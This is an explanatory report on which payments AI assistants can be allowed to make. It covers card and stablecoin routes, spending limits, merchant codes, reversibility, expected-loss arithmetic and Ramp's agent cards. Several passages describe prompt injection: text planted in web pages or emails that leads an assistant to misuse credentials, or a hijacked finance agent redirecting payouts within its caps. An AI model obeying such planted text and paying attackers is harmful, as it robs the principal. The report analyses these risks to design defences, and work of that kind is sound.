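# Delegated spending authority for AI assistants: which payments to allow and which to withhold

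## What does it mean to let an AI assistant spend money?

Delegated spending authority is the set of payments that a person or firm has permitted an AI assistant to make. An AI assistant is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks for someone; the payments industry mostly calls it an agent. The principal is the person or firm that the assistant works for and whose money it spends. The authority may cover a single purchase, or it may be a standing authority, which lets the assistant repeatedly make payments of a given kind without asking.

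Plenty of software helps people shop without having authority to spend their money. Daly (2026), in *Fed's Waller Eyes Agentic AI Commerce*, reports that Federal Reserve Governor Christopher Waller distinguished assisted from delegated buying in a speech at a payments conference in Miami in September 2026. In assisted buying, the software finds products and the buyer stays in control, whereas in delegated buying, the buyer authorizes the software to shop and pay by itself, perhaps within some constraints. The distinction is slightly less clear in actual products. Hill, in *Giving agents the ability to pay*, describes a wallet from the payments company Stripe that, at launch, required the user to approve each request before the assistant received anything to pay with.

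By autumn 2026, both consumers and firms had assistants that could make payments. Meta's assistant Muse, launched on September 8, can pay at an online checkout, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer AI Agents Put the Subscription Economy on Notice* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) covers an account that Ant International introduced for businesses, from which agents can move money under set permissions. Roberts's *AI agents are shopping like never before* (2026) describes a Mastercard video in which a granola bar maker gives her agent $400 to build and run a social media campaign.

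It is harder to tell how much of this is habit and how much is launch publicity. Mastercard's head of product told Roberts that the market was at "a bit of a turning point", but Mastercard sells the tools. According to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), which covers a meeting at the law firm in July, payments over x402, an open protocol that software can use to pay online, had tapered off. This raised the question of whether incentives had inflated the early numbers. Muse arrived after that meeting, but Waller still said in late September that market participants broadly agree the business is in an early phase, according to webindia123's *Agentic commerce could significantly reshape payments as adoption scales* (2026).

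According to Mastercard, one in ten consumers would let an agent complete a purchase on its own, but PYMNTS's *AI Shopping Agents Put New Pressure on Payments Companies* (2026) reports that 48% would let an autonomous assistant manage their subscriptions. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, and managing a subscription may mean little more than cancelling it. Still, people's trust probably depends on what the money is for.

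For example, the owners of a two-person online shop might let their assistant spend up to $200 a month on subscriptions (an email newsletter tool and some design software), $1,500 on advertising, and $800 on computing (rented servers and charges for using AI models). They might forbid transfers (money sent to somebody without a purchase in return) and investments. Each of the three figures is a cap, a maximum amount per payment or per period, and together they come to $2,500 a month.

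### The parties, and one card purchase

The Government of Canada's *How card payment transactions work* lists the parties to a card payment as the customer, the merchant, the merchant's payment processor and the issuer, which is the bank or company that provided the card. A payment network such as Visa or Mastercard connects them. Delegation adds the assistant and its provider, the company that runs the software. *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reports that when Visa connected its network to ChatGPT in June 2026, OpenAI, as the provider, supplied the technology that makes decisions and initiates purchases, and Visa supplied payment authorisation and fraud monitoring.

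Suppose the shop's assistant decides that the owners need a photo-editing tool at $30 a month. It goes to the seller's website, picks a plan and enters card details at the checkout. These could be the details of the owners' own card or of a temporary substitute. The wallet Hill describes issues a one-time card that works only for a set amount, currency and merchant, and the assistant never gets the real card details.

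The seller's system passes the details to its payment processor, which sends a request through the card network to the issuer. According to Increase, a company that provides banking services to software developers, the request must contain the card number, expiry date and amount; other details are optional or conditional. The issuer checks that the card is valid and has enough money or credit behind it, applies its own risk rules, and sends back an approval or a decline before the checkout page finishes loading.

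At this point no money has moved. The approval is a message that usually places a hold on the funds, reducing the owners' available balance, as Silicon Canals explains. The seller later submits the sale in a batch with the rest of the day's transactions. The processor then requests the funds through the network, and the issuers send them. By the end, the purchase amount has moved from the buyer's account to the seller's bank account, according to the Philadelphia Fed (2013).

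For anyone who hopes to control an assistant, the approval step matters most, because a company other than the assistant's provider can then refuse the payment before money moves. Card issuers used to ask whether the card belonged to a person entitled to use it, but the answer no longer settles much. According to Waller, in Daly's report, the new question is whether the agent has authority to pay on the buyer's behalf. The shop's owners told their software assistant some weeks ago that it could spend "up to $200 a month on subscriptions", but they never told anyone to buy a $30 photo-editing tool.

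Most payment law regimes require that a payment order trace back to an authorised instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised agent, according to Fintech News Singapore, which sets out a framework from the International Monetary Fund. An assistant, however, may make a payment that no one specifically instructed it to make. The IMF's *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (2026) describes this as a shift from human instructions to machine decisions. One proposed way to connect such payments to an authorised instruction is a mandate, which is a record, often digitally signed, of what the principal has authorised.

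### Four routes for the money

A payment route is a system for carrying money. The main ones are cards, direct debit, bank transfer and stablecoin wallets, and they differ in who starts each payment and what the assistant must hold to make one.

| Route | Who starts each payment | What the assistant must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Card | The merchant, once it has the card details | The card details, or a substitute number with limits attached |
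| Direct debit | The merchant, under a permission to collect | The bank account details at sign-up, and nothing afterwards |
| Bank transfer | The payer | A login to the bank account, or an access token from the bank |
| Stablecoin wallet | The payer | The wallet's private key, or a restricted key |

*AI agents will require a brand new set of payments rails*, by Lau, describes cards as a "pull" model, in which the payer hands over details and the merchant pulls the money. Lau's company, Alchemy, builds for stablecoins, a rival to cards, and he thinks cards will lose out, but his description is fair. Direct debit is a more open-ended kind of pull. The payer gives a business permission to collect from a bank account, and the business then starts every collection, often for amounts that vary. If an assistant signs the shop up for a direct debit, that one decision can lead to many later payments,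 even if the assistant no longer holds any credential or has stopped running.

In a bank transfer, the payer instructs the bank to send money to a named account, so the assistant needs a way to instruct the bank. A full login is the crudest option because it generally gives access to the whole account. An access token can give narrower access, if the bank offers one.

Stablecoins are digital tokens, recorded on a blockchain, whose issuers aim to hold them at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The payer sends them by signing with a private key, a long secret number. Whoever has the key can control the wallet without anyone else's approval, which *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls a poor fit for autonomous agents. It proposes a wallet with built-in spending caps, time limits and approved payees, which hold even when the software using the wallet misbehaves. See and Tan (2026), of Singapore's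 central bank and its media regulator, write in *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* that stablecoins settle some payments faster and are available across borders and time zones, which suits software that pays often and at odd hours.

However an assistant pays, the most that can be lost depends on what its credentials allow. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants text in a web page or email to make an assistant act against its principal. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security research on paying agents, warns that this can lead an agent to reveal or misuse any credentials it holds. The survey recommends limiting permissions to a narrow task and avoiding broad standing access to a wallet or account. For example, a thief could spend at most $30 with a one-time card limited to that amount at one merchant, but could take the whole balance with a banking login.

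A consumer's assistant might need only a card, but a firm's will probably need more. Waller expects agents that buy from other businesses to use wires, instant payments and the Automated Clearing House (the American network for direct debits and ordinary bank transfers) as well as cards. Agent payment protocols vary in whether they use cards or stablecoins, and they don't yet work together, according to *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog. So a cap that the shop's owners set with their card issuer limits spending only on that card.

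Payment type, which classifies payments by purpose (subscriptions, advertising, computing, transfers, investment), is easy to confuse with route. The shop could pay the same advertising bill by card, direct debit or bank transfer. Its rule against transfers concerns the purpose of a payment. If the owners enforce that rule by blocking the assistant from using bank transfers, it also can't pay an advertising agency that accepts only bank transfers.

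### Four kinds of limit

However an assistant pays, its principal can restrict payments by amount, payee, time and purpose. Product descriptions tend not to distinguish these limits clearly. FinTech Weekly's *How Payments Infrastructure Must Evolve for Agentic Commerce* recommends spending caps, which limit amount, merchant category controls, which roughly limit purpose, and permissions that expire, which limit time.

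A limit on the amount is the simplest kind. Every card request includes the amount, so the issuer can compare it with a cap. A monthly cap takes a little more work because somebody has to keep a running total, and an issuer can total only the payments that pass through it.

A payee limit restricts who may receive money, either through an allowlist, which permits only the payees on it, or a blocklist, which permits everyone else. Issuers can check payees fairly well, though the merchant's name isn't always informative. Visa's manual of data standards for merchants (2025) allows 25 characters for the name, and an online marketplace may enter its own name instead of the seller's. A time limit, such as one that stops a card from working on the last day of a campaign, can be enforced by checking only the date and time.

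The shop's rules mostly specify purposes ("subscriptions", "advertising" and "computing") rather than sums, sellers or dates. When Waller explained why business purchasing suits delegation, he mentioned approved suppliers and budget limits. A bank can check both, because they limit the payee and the amount, but it has no comparable way to check the purpose of a payment.

### Why purpose is hard for a bank to see

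A card issuer's closest indication of what was bought is the merchant category code, or MCC, a four-digit number that describes the merchant's primary business. Visa bases this on annual sales volume. The merchant's acquirer, the bank or processor that handles its card sales, assigns the code. Visa gives the example of a shop that sells books, stationery, newspapers and music CDs. Books bring in most of the money, so the shop gets the bookshop code, and a CD bought there is coded as a bookshop purchase.

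An international standard defines merchant category codes, but acquirers can categorise merchants differently, according to Fiserv's *Merchants Category Codes*. Visa lets a merchant with several lines of business either put all its sales under the code for the largest line or use a separate code for each. Some codes describe how a merchant sells, such as by catalogue or telephone, rather than what it sells.

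Each of the shop's three budgets fits this system badly. Subscription is a way of billing that almost any kind of business can use. Visa has a code for subscription merchants that sell on "negative option" terms, where charges continue until the customer cancels, but its example of an online software seller has a code for digital goods. An issuer that allowed only the subscription code could therefore decline the payment for the photo-editing tool.

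Advertising has its own code, but the granola maker's $400 campaign also included images, music and a script, whose sellers may not be in the advertising business. Google sells computing, advertising and subscriptions to office software, so the merchant's name alone would not show which budget a payment to Google belongs in.

Better codes would solve only part of this. Suppose the shop's assistant pays $50 for use of an AI image model. The owners might count the $50 as advertising if the model makes pictures for an advertisement, as computing if it tidies up product photos, or as a subscription if the money buys a monthly plan. The payment and the item are the same in all three cases. The right category depends on the assistant's task and how the owners keep their books, and the card request includes neither. The assistant's provider may have a record of the task, the merchant has the order,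 and the issuer has a name, a code and an amount. This is a small example of what Mastercard calls "the decisive challenge" of turning delegated intent into enforceable constraints.

Merchant codes let a card issuer recognise many of the payments the owners have forbidden more reliably than it can recognise a permitted one. Visa requires merchants to put sales of cryptocurrency, money orders and travellers' cheques under particular codes even when such sales are a sideline, and money-transfer businesses also have a code. A bank transfer has no merchant code, only an account number, a name, an amount and perhaps a reference typed by the payer. A basic stablecoin payment carries a wallet address and an amount.

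An issuer that saw only amounts could hold the shop's assistant to $2,500 a month in total. It would have no grounds to object if the assistant spent the full amount on advertising, $1,000 more than the owners allowed for ads.

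## Why might a subscription be allowed and a transfer withheld?

The owners of the online shop let their assistant spend $1,500 a month on advertising but don't let it transfer even $15, so the difference can't be due to the amounts. There are six plausible reasons for treating one type of payment more strictly than another: the owners may be unable to get the money back, they may not know the payee, losses may grow quickly before anyone notices, the payment may require a lot of judgement, it may be especially useful to a thief, or a company may need a licence to make it on other people's behalf.

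Regulators and researchers use similar lists for AI agents in general. IMDA, Singapore's media regulator, tells organisations that the risk of an agent's actions depends on the agent's autonomy and on the actions' scope and reversibility. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on automating software security, has five criteria for how far to automate an action: how much harm a mistake would do, whether and how quickly someone can undo it, how much time there is for review, whether anyone can check the result independently of the AI model, and whether an adversary can influence the inputs. It ranks reversibility first, because reversibility "converts an error into a cost".

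### Whether the owners can get the money back

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes and suggests how much freedom an agent should have with each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The principal can restore the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change | Act, then notify |
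| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

No payment can be R1, because an outsider has received the money. A monthly subscription fits R2 fairly well, since the owners can cancel it and lose only one month's fee. A transfer to a stranger is R3 at best, because getting it back depends on the recipient's goodwill or a bank's help. So far this matches the owners' rules, which give the assistant a budget for subscriptions but require it to ask before each transfer.

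Advertising doesn't fit, because Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if someone can delete the content later. Under their scheme, the shop's assistant should never launch an advertisement by itself. The shop also can't recover money spent on an advertisement that has run or on computing it has already used.

A scale designed for financial firms has the opposite problem, because it would presumably put a $30 subscription and a $10,000 wire in the same class. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) grades twelve classes of action mainly by reversibility. Placing a hold or making a trade within a cancellation window counts as partially reversible. Moving funds counts as irreversible, and that class includes "payment execution" as well as wires.

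Asking how much of the money can be recovered, and at what cost, is more useful than asking only whether a payment can be reversed. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) argues that knowing whether an action is reversible isn't always enough to judge its safety. It distinguishes a weak reversal cost, which assumes the cheapest way of undoing the action succeeds, from a strong one, which must hold whatever happens. If a seller offers refunds, the shop's weak cost is low, but its strong cost is higher because the seller might refuse. Even a full refund may not repair everything. If the assistant cancels the wrong newsletter tool, for example, the owners might recover the fee for its replacement but lose their mailing list.

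Assistants may not have the information to make such distinctions. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, lets toolmakers give a tool labels such as read-only or destructive. When Waghmare and Sufi mapped these labels onto their five classes, no combination corresponded to R2. An assistant that relied on the labels alone couldn't tell a refundable purchase from an unrecoverable one.

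### Payees, speed and judgement

The shop buys most of its advertising and computing from a few large companies, so the owners will know where to complain if a payment goes wrong. A transfer can go to anybody with an account number, but the owners could let the assistant transfer money only into their own savings account. They would then know the payee better than they know the seller of the photo-editing tool.

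A card that works at only one merchant also fixes the payee. In *I Let an AI Register a Domain With My Credit Card*, Bartolome describes how his assistant suggested paying for a web domain with a virtual card, which its owner can lock to one seller.

Losses also grow at different speeds. A mistaken subscription costs the same every month, whereas an advertising or computing bill can grow by the hour, and a transfer can lose the whole amount at once. Frequent checks help with an advertising campaign because the owners can stop it partway, but they don't help once a transfer has gone through.

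Judgement matters partly because it makes mistakes harder to see. The owners can check a $30 plan against the seller's price page, but they can't judge an investment by a few months of results, since a careful purchase of shares may lose money and a reckless one may make some. Borrowing requires guessing whether the shop will earn enough to repay the loan. Gifts require knowing whom the owners want to be generous to, which they may never have told the assistant.

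### Thieves and licences

A thief who takes control of the shop's assistant has little use for a newsletter tool and would much rather have money he can move on and keep. Americans lost $11.366 billion to scams paid in cryptocurrency in 2025, more than half of all reported losses, according to FBI figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Criminals can launder cryptocurrency easily, and victims often can't recover it. Gift cards are similarly attractive because whoever has the code can spend the balance.

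Thieves can still exploit the permitted payment types. They could use the shop's advertising budget to promote a scam, or its rented servers to mine cryptocurrency. These schemes take more work than a transfer and depend on a company that can close the account.

Licensing could also explain the difference, though it has little to do with the shop's losses. A company often needs a licence to send money or arrange investments or loans for other people, but usually doesn't need one to help them buy software. An assistant's provider might therefore withhold transfers even if they were perfectly safe.

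### Scoring eight payment types

The scores below show how much concern each criterion raises for a typical payment of each type. They are rough judgements, and an unusual payment could score quite differently.

| Payment type | Hard to undo | Unknown payee | Fast losses | Needs judgement | Useful to a thief | Needs a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
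| Advertising | High | Low | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Computing | High | Low | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Transfers | High | High | High | Medium | High | High |
| Investment | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Borrowing | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Gifts | High | Medium | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Cash-like payments | High | Medium | High | Low | High | Medium |

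Investment and borrowing get a medium score for being hard to undo because the owners can usually reverse them at a price, by selling shares, perhaps at a loss, or by repaying a loan with interest and fees. A cash-like payment is a purchase that works much like a transfer, such as a gift card, a wallet top-up or cryptocurrency. Its payee gets a medium score because the seller may be a familiar supermarket, even though a stranger ends up with the money.

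Transfers stand out, with five high scores. Investment has two, the same as advertising and computing, so a simple count gives no reason to allow those and withhold investment. Anyone defending that distinction would have to argue that judgement and licensing matter more than speed and the difficulty of getting money back. Cash-like payments and gifts have three high scores each, so a rule that forbids transfers but lets the assistant buy gift cards would be hard to defend.

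Other people could reasonably fill in the table differently. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft a reversibility class for each of 536 software tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150. He approved ratings for 148 of them, most proposed by an AI. Of these, 75 matched the draft and 67 were stricter. He left the other two tools unrated for lack of evidence. Both were Stripe payment tools, one for setting up recipients and one for converting currency.

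### Putting numbers on the line

Most of these criteria affect one of three quantities, which together give an expected loss:

**Expected loss = p × L × (1 − r)**

Here p is the chance of a wrong payment, L is the amount at risk, and r is the share that the owners recover. L is the daily spending multiplied by the number of days until someone notices, up to the cap. For a single transfer, L is the amount of the transfer, up to the cap. An unfamiliar payee, a difficult judgement or an interested thief raises p, and fast spending raises L, but the formula has no term for licensing.

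All the inputs below are assumptions, chosen to show how the formula behaves.

| Case | p | L | r | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising at $300 a day, 4 days to notice | 2% | $1,200 | 0 | $24 |
| Transfer of $10,000, no cap | 2% | $10,000 | 20% | $160 |
| Transfer, $1,500 cap | 2% | $1,500 | 20% | $24 |
| Transfer, $1,500 cap, no recovery | 2% | $1,500 | 0 | $30 |
| Transfer, $1,500 cap, more frequent mistakes or theft | 10% | $1,500 | 20% | $120 |

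The uncapped transfer looks far worse than the advertising, but a $1,500 cap removes the whole difference. Anyone who would withhold capped transfers but allow advertising must therefore believe that transfers have a higher p or a lower r than the values in the table's first three rows.

Lowering r makes little difference, because the expected loss rises by only $6 if the owners recover none of a capped transfer instead of 20%. They might also recover something, since the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) has a section on the bureau's Recovery Asset Team, which tries to get stolen money back. Irreversibility would matter more if advertising platforms refunded a large share of mistaken spending, but refunds for advertisements that have already run are presumably hard to get.

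A higher p makes a much bigger difference. At 10%, a capped transfer has an expected loss of $120, five times that of the advertising. Transfers are likely to have a higher p because anyone who can put text in front of the assistant can attempt a prompt injection, and a transfer would pay them directly. Theft also raises L, since an honest mistake might involve $90 out of a possible $1,500, but a thief will probably take all of it. The best case for withholding capped transfers therefore rests more on theft than on refunds.

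The cap must also cover the right period. If the $1,500 limit applies to each transfer, and the assistant makes ten transfers a month with a 2% chance of error on each, the expected monthly loss is $240 rather than $24.

The formula leaves out the benefit of delegation. An advertising campaign may need small changes every day, and asking the owners about each one would defeat the purpose of having an assistant. A two-person shop probably makes few transfers that aren't payments for something, and the owners can make each one themselves in a minute or two. Even if the expected losses were equal, withholding transfers would inconvenience the owners less than withholding advertising changes.

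An average can also hide how large a single loss could be. The shop's expected loss is only $160, but if something goes wrong, it loses $8,000 even after recovering 20%. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the worst case instead, counting the full amount sent to the wrong place before any refund, which is equivalent to setting r to zero.

In one example, a finance agent has to make four payouts of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves a main recipient and an alternative for each payout, and lets the agent switch at most one payout to its alternative. Suppose the correct plan switches the 12-unit payout, but an attacker controls the agent, and the payment system can't verify which plan is correct before the money is due.

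A cap on the total sent to alternatives has to be at least 12 units, or it would block the correct plan. The attacker can then send the 12-unit payout to its old recipient and all three smaller payouts to alternatives, so all 24 units go to the wrong people. If the system instead allows only one payment to an alternative, the attacker can misdirect 16 units, made up of the 12-unit payout and a 4-unit payout.

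Limiting the number of switches instead of their total value helps more with some payments than with others. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, it cut the worst-case loss by 16% to 17% with one set of payment amounts and by under 3% with another. It makes no difference if every payment is the same size. Still, the example shows that two sets of transfers with the same total can carry different risks, depending on who may receive the money and how often.

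### When an assistant should have standing permission

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes rules for handing tasks to AI agents, based partly on each task's criticality and reversibility. Criticality is how important a task is and how severe the consequences of failure would be. Reversibility is how far someone can undo the task's effects. The paper gives executing a financial trade, deleting a database and sending an external email as examples of irreversible tasks, and drafting an email as an example of a reversible one.

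Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind would give agents standing permissions for routine tasks that are low-stakes and easy to reverse. An agent would qualify by having credentials that others can verify, such as membership of an organisation, a current safety certificate or a good enough reputation score. In high-stakes areas such as healthcare, an agent would get access only when needed and only for the duration of the task, with human approval where appropriate. The stricter rule is partly meant to guard against prompt injection and similar tricks.

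Reversibility also determines what should happen after a failure. If a reversible part of a task fails, the system can automatically give it to another agent. If the task is irreversible and highly critical, the system must stop it immediately or bring in a human. Tomašev and colleagues also want "liability firebreaks" in long chains of agents, where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for renewed authority.

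A $30 subscription fits the conditions for standing permission. An advertising campaign is harder to classify because both its criticality and its reversibility are low. The shop's owners in effect deal with this by capping the spending at an amount they could accept losing. A cap makes a payment less critical but no easier to reverse, and it would do the same for a transfer.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* doesn't distinguish between types of payment, and some of its advice doesn't fit the usual distinction between subscriptions and transfers. It recommends caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight for agents that haven't yet earned trust, and lighter controls for those with a good reputation. It also says that certain classes of task, including financial transactions (and so, read literally, subscriptions), need mandatory checks that nobody can skip to save time or money.

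However, Tomašev and colleagues accept that elaborate precautions are sometimes not worthwhile for a small task. If the shop's assistant pays two cents each time it uses an AI model, asking the owners to approve each payment would be absurd. The framework is a proposal and includes no experiments on payments, so it offers reasons for these rules but no evidence of how much money they would save.

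### Costly payments on the permitted side

The $300-a-day advertising campaign puts $9,000 at risk if it has no cap and nobody checks it for 30 days. At a 2% chance of error, the expected loss is $180, more than the $160 for the uncapped transfer. The owners' $1,500 limit reduces the expected loss to $30. The cap, much more than the type of payment, makes the campaign tolerable.

Computing charges can build up even faster. Suppose the assistant starts a job that costs $100 an hour on Friday evening, and the owners discover it 60 hours later. The bill is $6,000, unless the $800 monthly cap stops the servers. Such an overrun could happen without theft or poor judgment by the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to exceed their budgets, or find that they need more, fairly often, because costs are hard to estimate precisely in complex environments.

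Subscriptions score low on every criterion in the table, but the scores don't reflect how charges add up when nobody notices them. A mistaken subscription at $30 a month costs $360 if it goes unnoticed for a year. Suppose that one in five of the assistant's subscriptions turns out to be useless and goes unnoticed for that long. With no refund, the expected loss on each new subscription is $72, three times that of the advertising campaign or the capped transfer. The $200 monthly cap doesn't limit this loss because a $30 charge is well below it, but an expiry date or a regular review would.

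Bartolome's domain purchase shows several of these problems in one small transaction. He writes that domain registrations last a year and are "non-refundable in practice". He worries that an assistant could choose the wrong plan, renew something, or accept an extra promoted on the checkout page. His assistant also opened an account in his name, which came with terms.

A subscription can create a legal commitment as well as a charge. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which proposes rules for software that acts inside people's accounts, recommends extra confirmation for high-risk actions, including irreversible financial transfers and "legally binding submissions". Agreeing to a 12-month contract arguably belongs in the second category, even if the first payment is only $30.

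### What powers of attorney set apart

People had to decide what an agent may do with someone else's money long before software could spend it. A power of attorney is a document that authorises one person, the agent, to act for another, the principal, often even when the principal is too ill to supervise. Many US states have adopted versions of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that lists powers by subject, such as real estate, stocks and bonds, banking, running a business, and taxes. On its standard form, the principal initials each subject they want to include, or a single line that covers them all.

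That single line doesn't cover everything. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023), for example, requires an express grant before an agent may make a gift, create or change certain trusts, change a beneficiary, change who takes over jointly owned property when an owner dies, or pass the agent's authority to someone else. The standard form lists such powers separately, under a warning that they could significantly reduce the principal's property or change who receives it.

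The model law singles out these powers because they put the principal's property and estate plan at risk. It makes clear that nobody can infer them from a general grant. A gift leaves the principal poorer with nothing in return, and an agent might be tempted to choose the recipient with his own interests in mind. A change of beneficiary can redirect an inheritance without a payment that would appear on a bank statement.

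The model law does allow gifts if the principal grants the power to make them. By default, the agent may then give each recipient up to the annual federal gift tax exclusion, but the principal can raise or lower that limit. Gifts must also fit what the principal wants. If the agent doesn't know, he must consider the principal's best interest, including the size of the estate, future needs, taxes and past giving. An agent who isn't the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant can't use the power to benefit himself or his dependants unless the document allows it.

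The model law only partly supports the line that the shop's owners have drawn. A general grant lets an agent buy and sell shares, trade options, borrow money and move funds electronically, though the owners might want to keep investment and borrowing from software. Whether a transfer needs a special grant depends on its purpose. Moving money between the principal's own accounts is ordinary banking, but sending the same amount to a friend for nothing in return is a gift.

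The comparison has limits. The law can be generous with human agents because the principal chooses someone they trust, and that person has legal duties of good faith and loyalty. A sensible brother also won't empty the account because of instructions hidden on a web page, but an AI assistant might. A principal might therefore reasonably give a brother a general power over investments and still refuse one to an assistant.

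The rule that an agent needs an express grant to pass on its authority may carry over better. Hsu and colleagues place creating sub-agents, or giving credentials to other agents, at the far end of their scale, after wires and regulatory filings, because it amplifies what an agent can do. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) argues that authority should narrow each time one agent hands a task to another. Tomašev and colleagues would likewise let an agent pass on only the access the smaller task requires. If the shop's assistant hires another agent to produce a $100 video, it should give that agent authority to spend only $100 of the $1,500 advertising budget.

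## Which payments do current products allow and block?

Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and expense software, offers an "agent card" that an AI assistant can use at online checkouts. As of July 2026, Ramp's *Limits & restrictions* lists thirteen merchant category codes for which the card won't work. Ramp doesn't give its reasons or group the codes, but they fall roughly into six groups.

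| Group | Blocked codes |
|---|---|
| Money and investment | 6012 (financial institutions), 6051 (cash-like purchases), 6211 (securities brokers and dealers) |
| Betting | 7995 |
| Medicines and tobacco | 5122 (drugs and druggists' sundries), 5912 (pharmacies), 5993 (cigar stores) |
| Dating and games | 7273 (dating services), 5816 (digital games) |
| Direct marketing | 5966 (outbound telemarketing), 5967 (inbound telemarketing), 5968 (subscriptions) |
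| Computer networks | 4816 (computer network and information services) |

The money group comes closest to the online shop's rule against transfers and investments. According to Visa, code 6211 is for firms licensed to deal in stocks, bonds, commodities and mutual funds. Code 6051 covers cryptocurrency, foreign currency, money orders and travellers' cheques sold by non-banks, and 6012 covers the same things sold by banks. Both codes also cover loan repayments, so the shop's assistant couldn't use the card to repay the owners' business loan, even though it's a routine payment to a lender they know.

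Most of the other groups probably reflect the card industry's general caution. *Card limits*, a help page for an ordinary payment card, also lists betting, dating and telemarketing as blocked, along with jewellers, pawn shops and automated petrol pumps. Ramp's list is therefore weak evidence about which purchases are too risky for an AI assistant in particular.

The list also omits codes that the shop's owners would most want it to include. Mastercard's *Quick Reference Booklet* (2024) includes codes for money transfers (4829) and cash-like purchases from financial institutions (6050), but Ramp lists neither. It also omits 6540, which Visa requires for businesses that mainly sell or reload stored-value cards. A supermarket that sells gift cards will normally have a grocery code, which Ramp doesn't list either.

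Going by Ramp's published list alone, an assistant couldn't buy shares but could load a prepaid card. Ramp might refuse such payments on other grounds, and its customers can add their own merchant rules.

### Would the shop's permitted payments get through?

Two of the blocked codes could interfere with the shop's purchases, because its assistant is supposed to buy subscriptions and computing. Blocking 5968, the code for subscriptions sold by direct marketing, should cause few problems because software sellers usually have other codes. Mastercard has 5734 for software stores and 5817 for software applications sold as digital goods. Trading 212, a broker that also offers a payment card, describes 7372 as the code for programming, systems design and data processing. Ramp blocks none of these three codes.

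Code 4816 is a more serious problem. A company that rents out servers or hosts websites could plausibly have this code, though it might have 7372 instead. Interlace's *Merchant Category Codes (MCC)* lists 4816 as a code for business use, next to advertising and programming, so Ramp is blocking a category that another card company considers ordinary.

The owners can't easily find out in advance which merchant category code a computing company has, and the code may be wrong. *Miscoded Merchants Can Be a Seven-Figure Mistake*, a Digital Transactions article by a firm that sells risk-management services, reports that penalties on acquirers for miscoded merchants have reached seven figures.

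Advertising payments will probably go through on Ramp, which doesn't block agents from using the advertising code, 7311. Tagada, a payments company, says that Google Ads and most digital advertising platforms charge under that code. Card companies disagree about which other codes count as advertising. Float's *MCC Mapping for Merchant Category Controls* also includes 5967 and 5968 in its "Advertising" category, so a business that allows advertising on a Float card allows two codes that Ramp blocks for agents.

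How a seller bills matters more than any of these codes. Ramp's *Agent Cards* says each purchase gets a new card number that works at one merchant, up to the requested amount. The number expires after the first authorisation or 12 hours, whichever comes first. The card doesn't support later charges that a merchant initiates using saved card details, and Ramp warns that this affects subscriptions, recurring billing and metered spending on AI. Ramp plans to add support for these charges.

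| The shop's payment | Likely code | Does Ramp block the code? | Does the billing work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo-editing tool, $30 a month | 5734, 5817 or 7372 | No | First month only |
| Online advertising | 7311 | No | Only if the shop pays in advance |
| Rented servers and AI models | 7372 or 4816 | Only 4816 | Not if the seller charges by usage |

The assistant could buy the first month of the photo-editing tool, but the seller's second charge would fail. Advertising platforms usually charge a saved card as the advertisements run, so the shop would need a platform that accepts prepayment. The agent card therefore suits a one-time purchase, such as a $500 office chair, better than any of the three things the owners want their assistant to buy.

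This helps somewhat, because the shop would pay for only the first month of a forgotten subscription, unless the assistant had agreed to a longer contract.

Like Ramp, the payments provider Reap doesn't yet support recurring payments for agents. It requires the user to approve every purchase, but plans to let one approval cover later charges up to a ceiling.

Ramp's card also can't handle 3D Secure, an extra identity check for online card payments. Ramp says this affects purchases in the European Economic Area, Britain, India, Japan, Australia and a few other places. The card might therefore not work with a British seller of photo-editing software, whatever the seller's merchant category code.

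### What Ramp allows outside its cards

Ramp's blocklist applies to agent cards, but an assistant connected to Ramp has other ways to pay. Ramp's *Payments*, as of November 2026, describes two. One uses a Stripe protocol that lets software respond directly to a seller's payment request. It is still subject to the limits of the customer's "fund", Ramp's word for a budget with rules attached. The other uses x402 and draws on a separate stablecoin wallet. Ramp warns that card and fund controls "do not necessarily apply" to it.

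A computing company that Ramp's card blocks under code 4816 could therefore still sell to the shop's assistant over x402, if it accepts such payments. A blocklist on one payment route doesn't stop the same type of payment on another. Ramp offers x402 payments only as early access, so few customers may be using them.

As of November 25, 2026, Ramp's *Agent Tools* lists 224 functions that an assistant can call, subject to the user's permissions. One moves money from the company's checking account into its x402 wallet. Ramp describes this transfer as irreversible and instructs the assistant to confirm the account and the amount with the user first. The transfer is less dangerous than a payment to a stranger because the money stays in the company's name. However, it increases what the assistant can spend outside the card rules.

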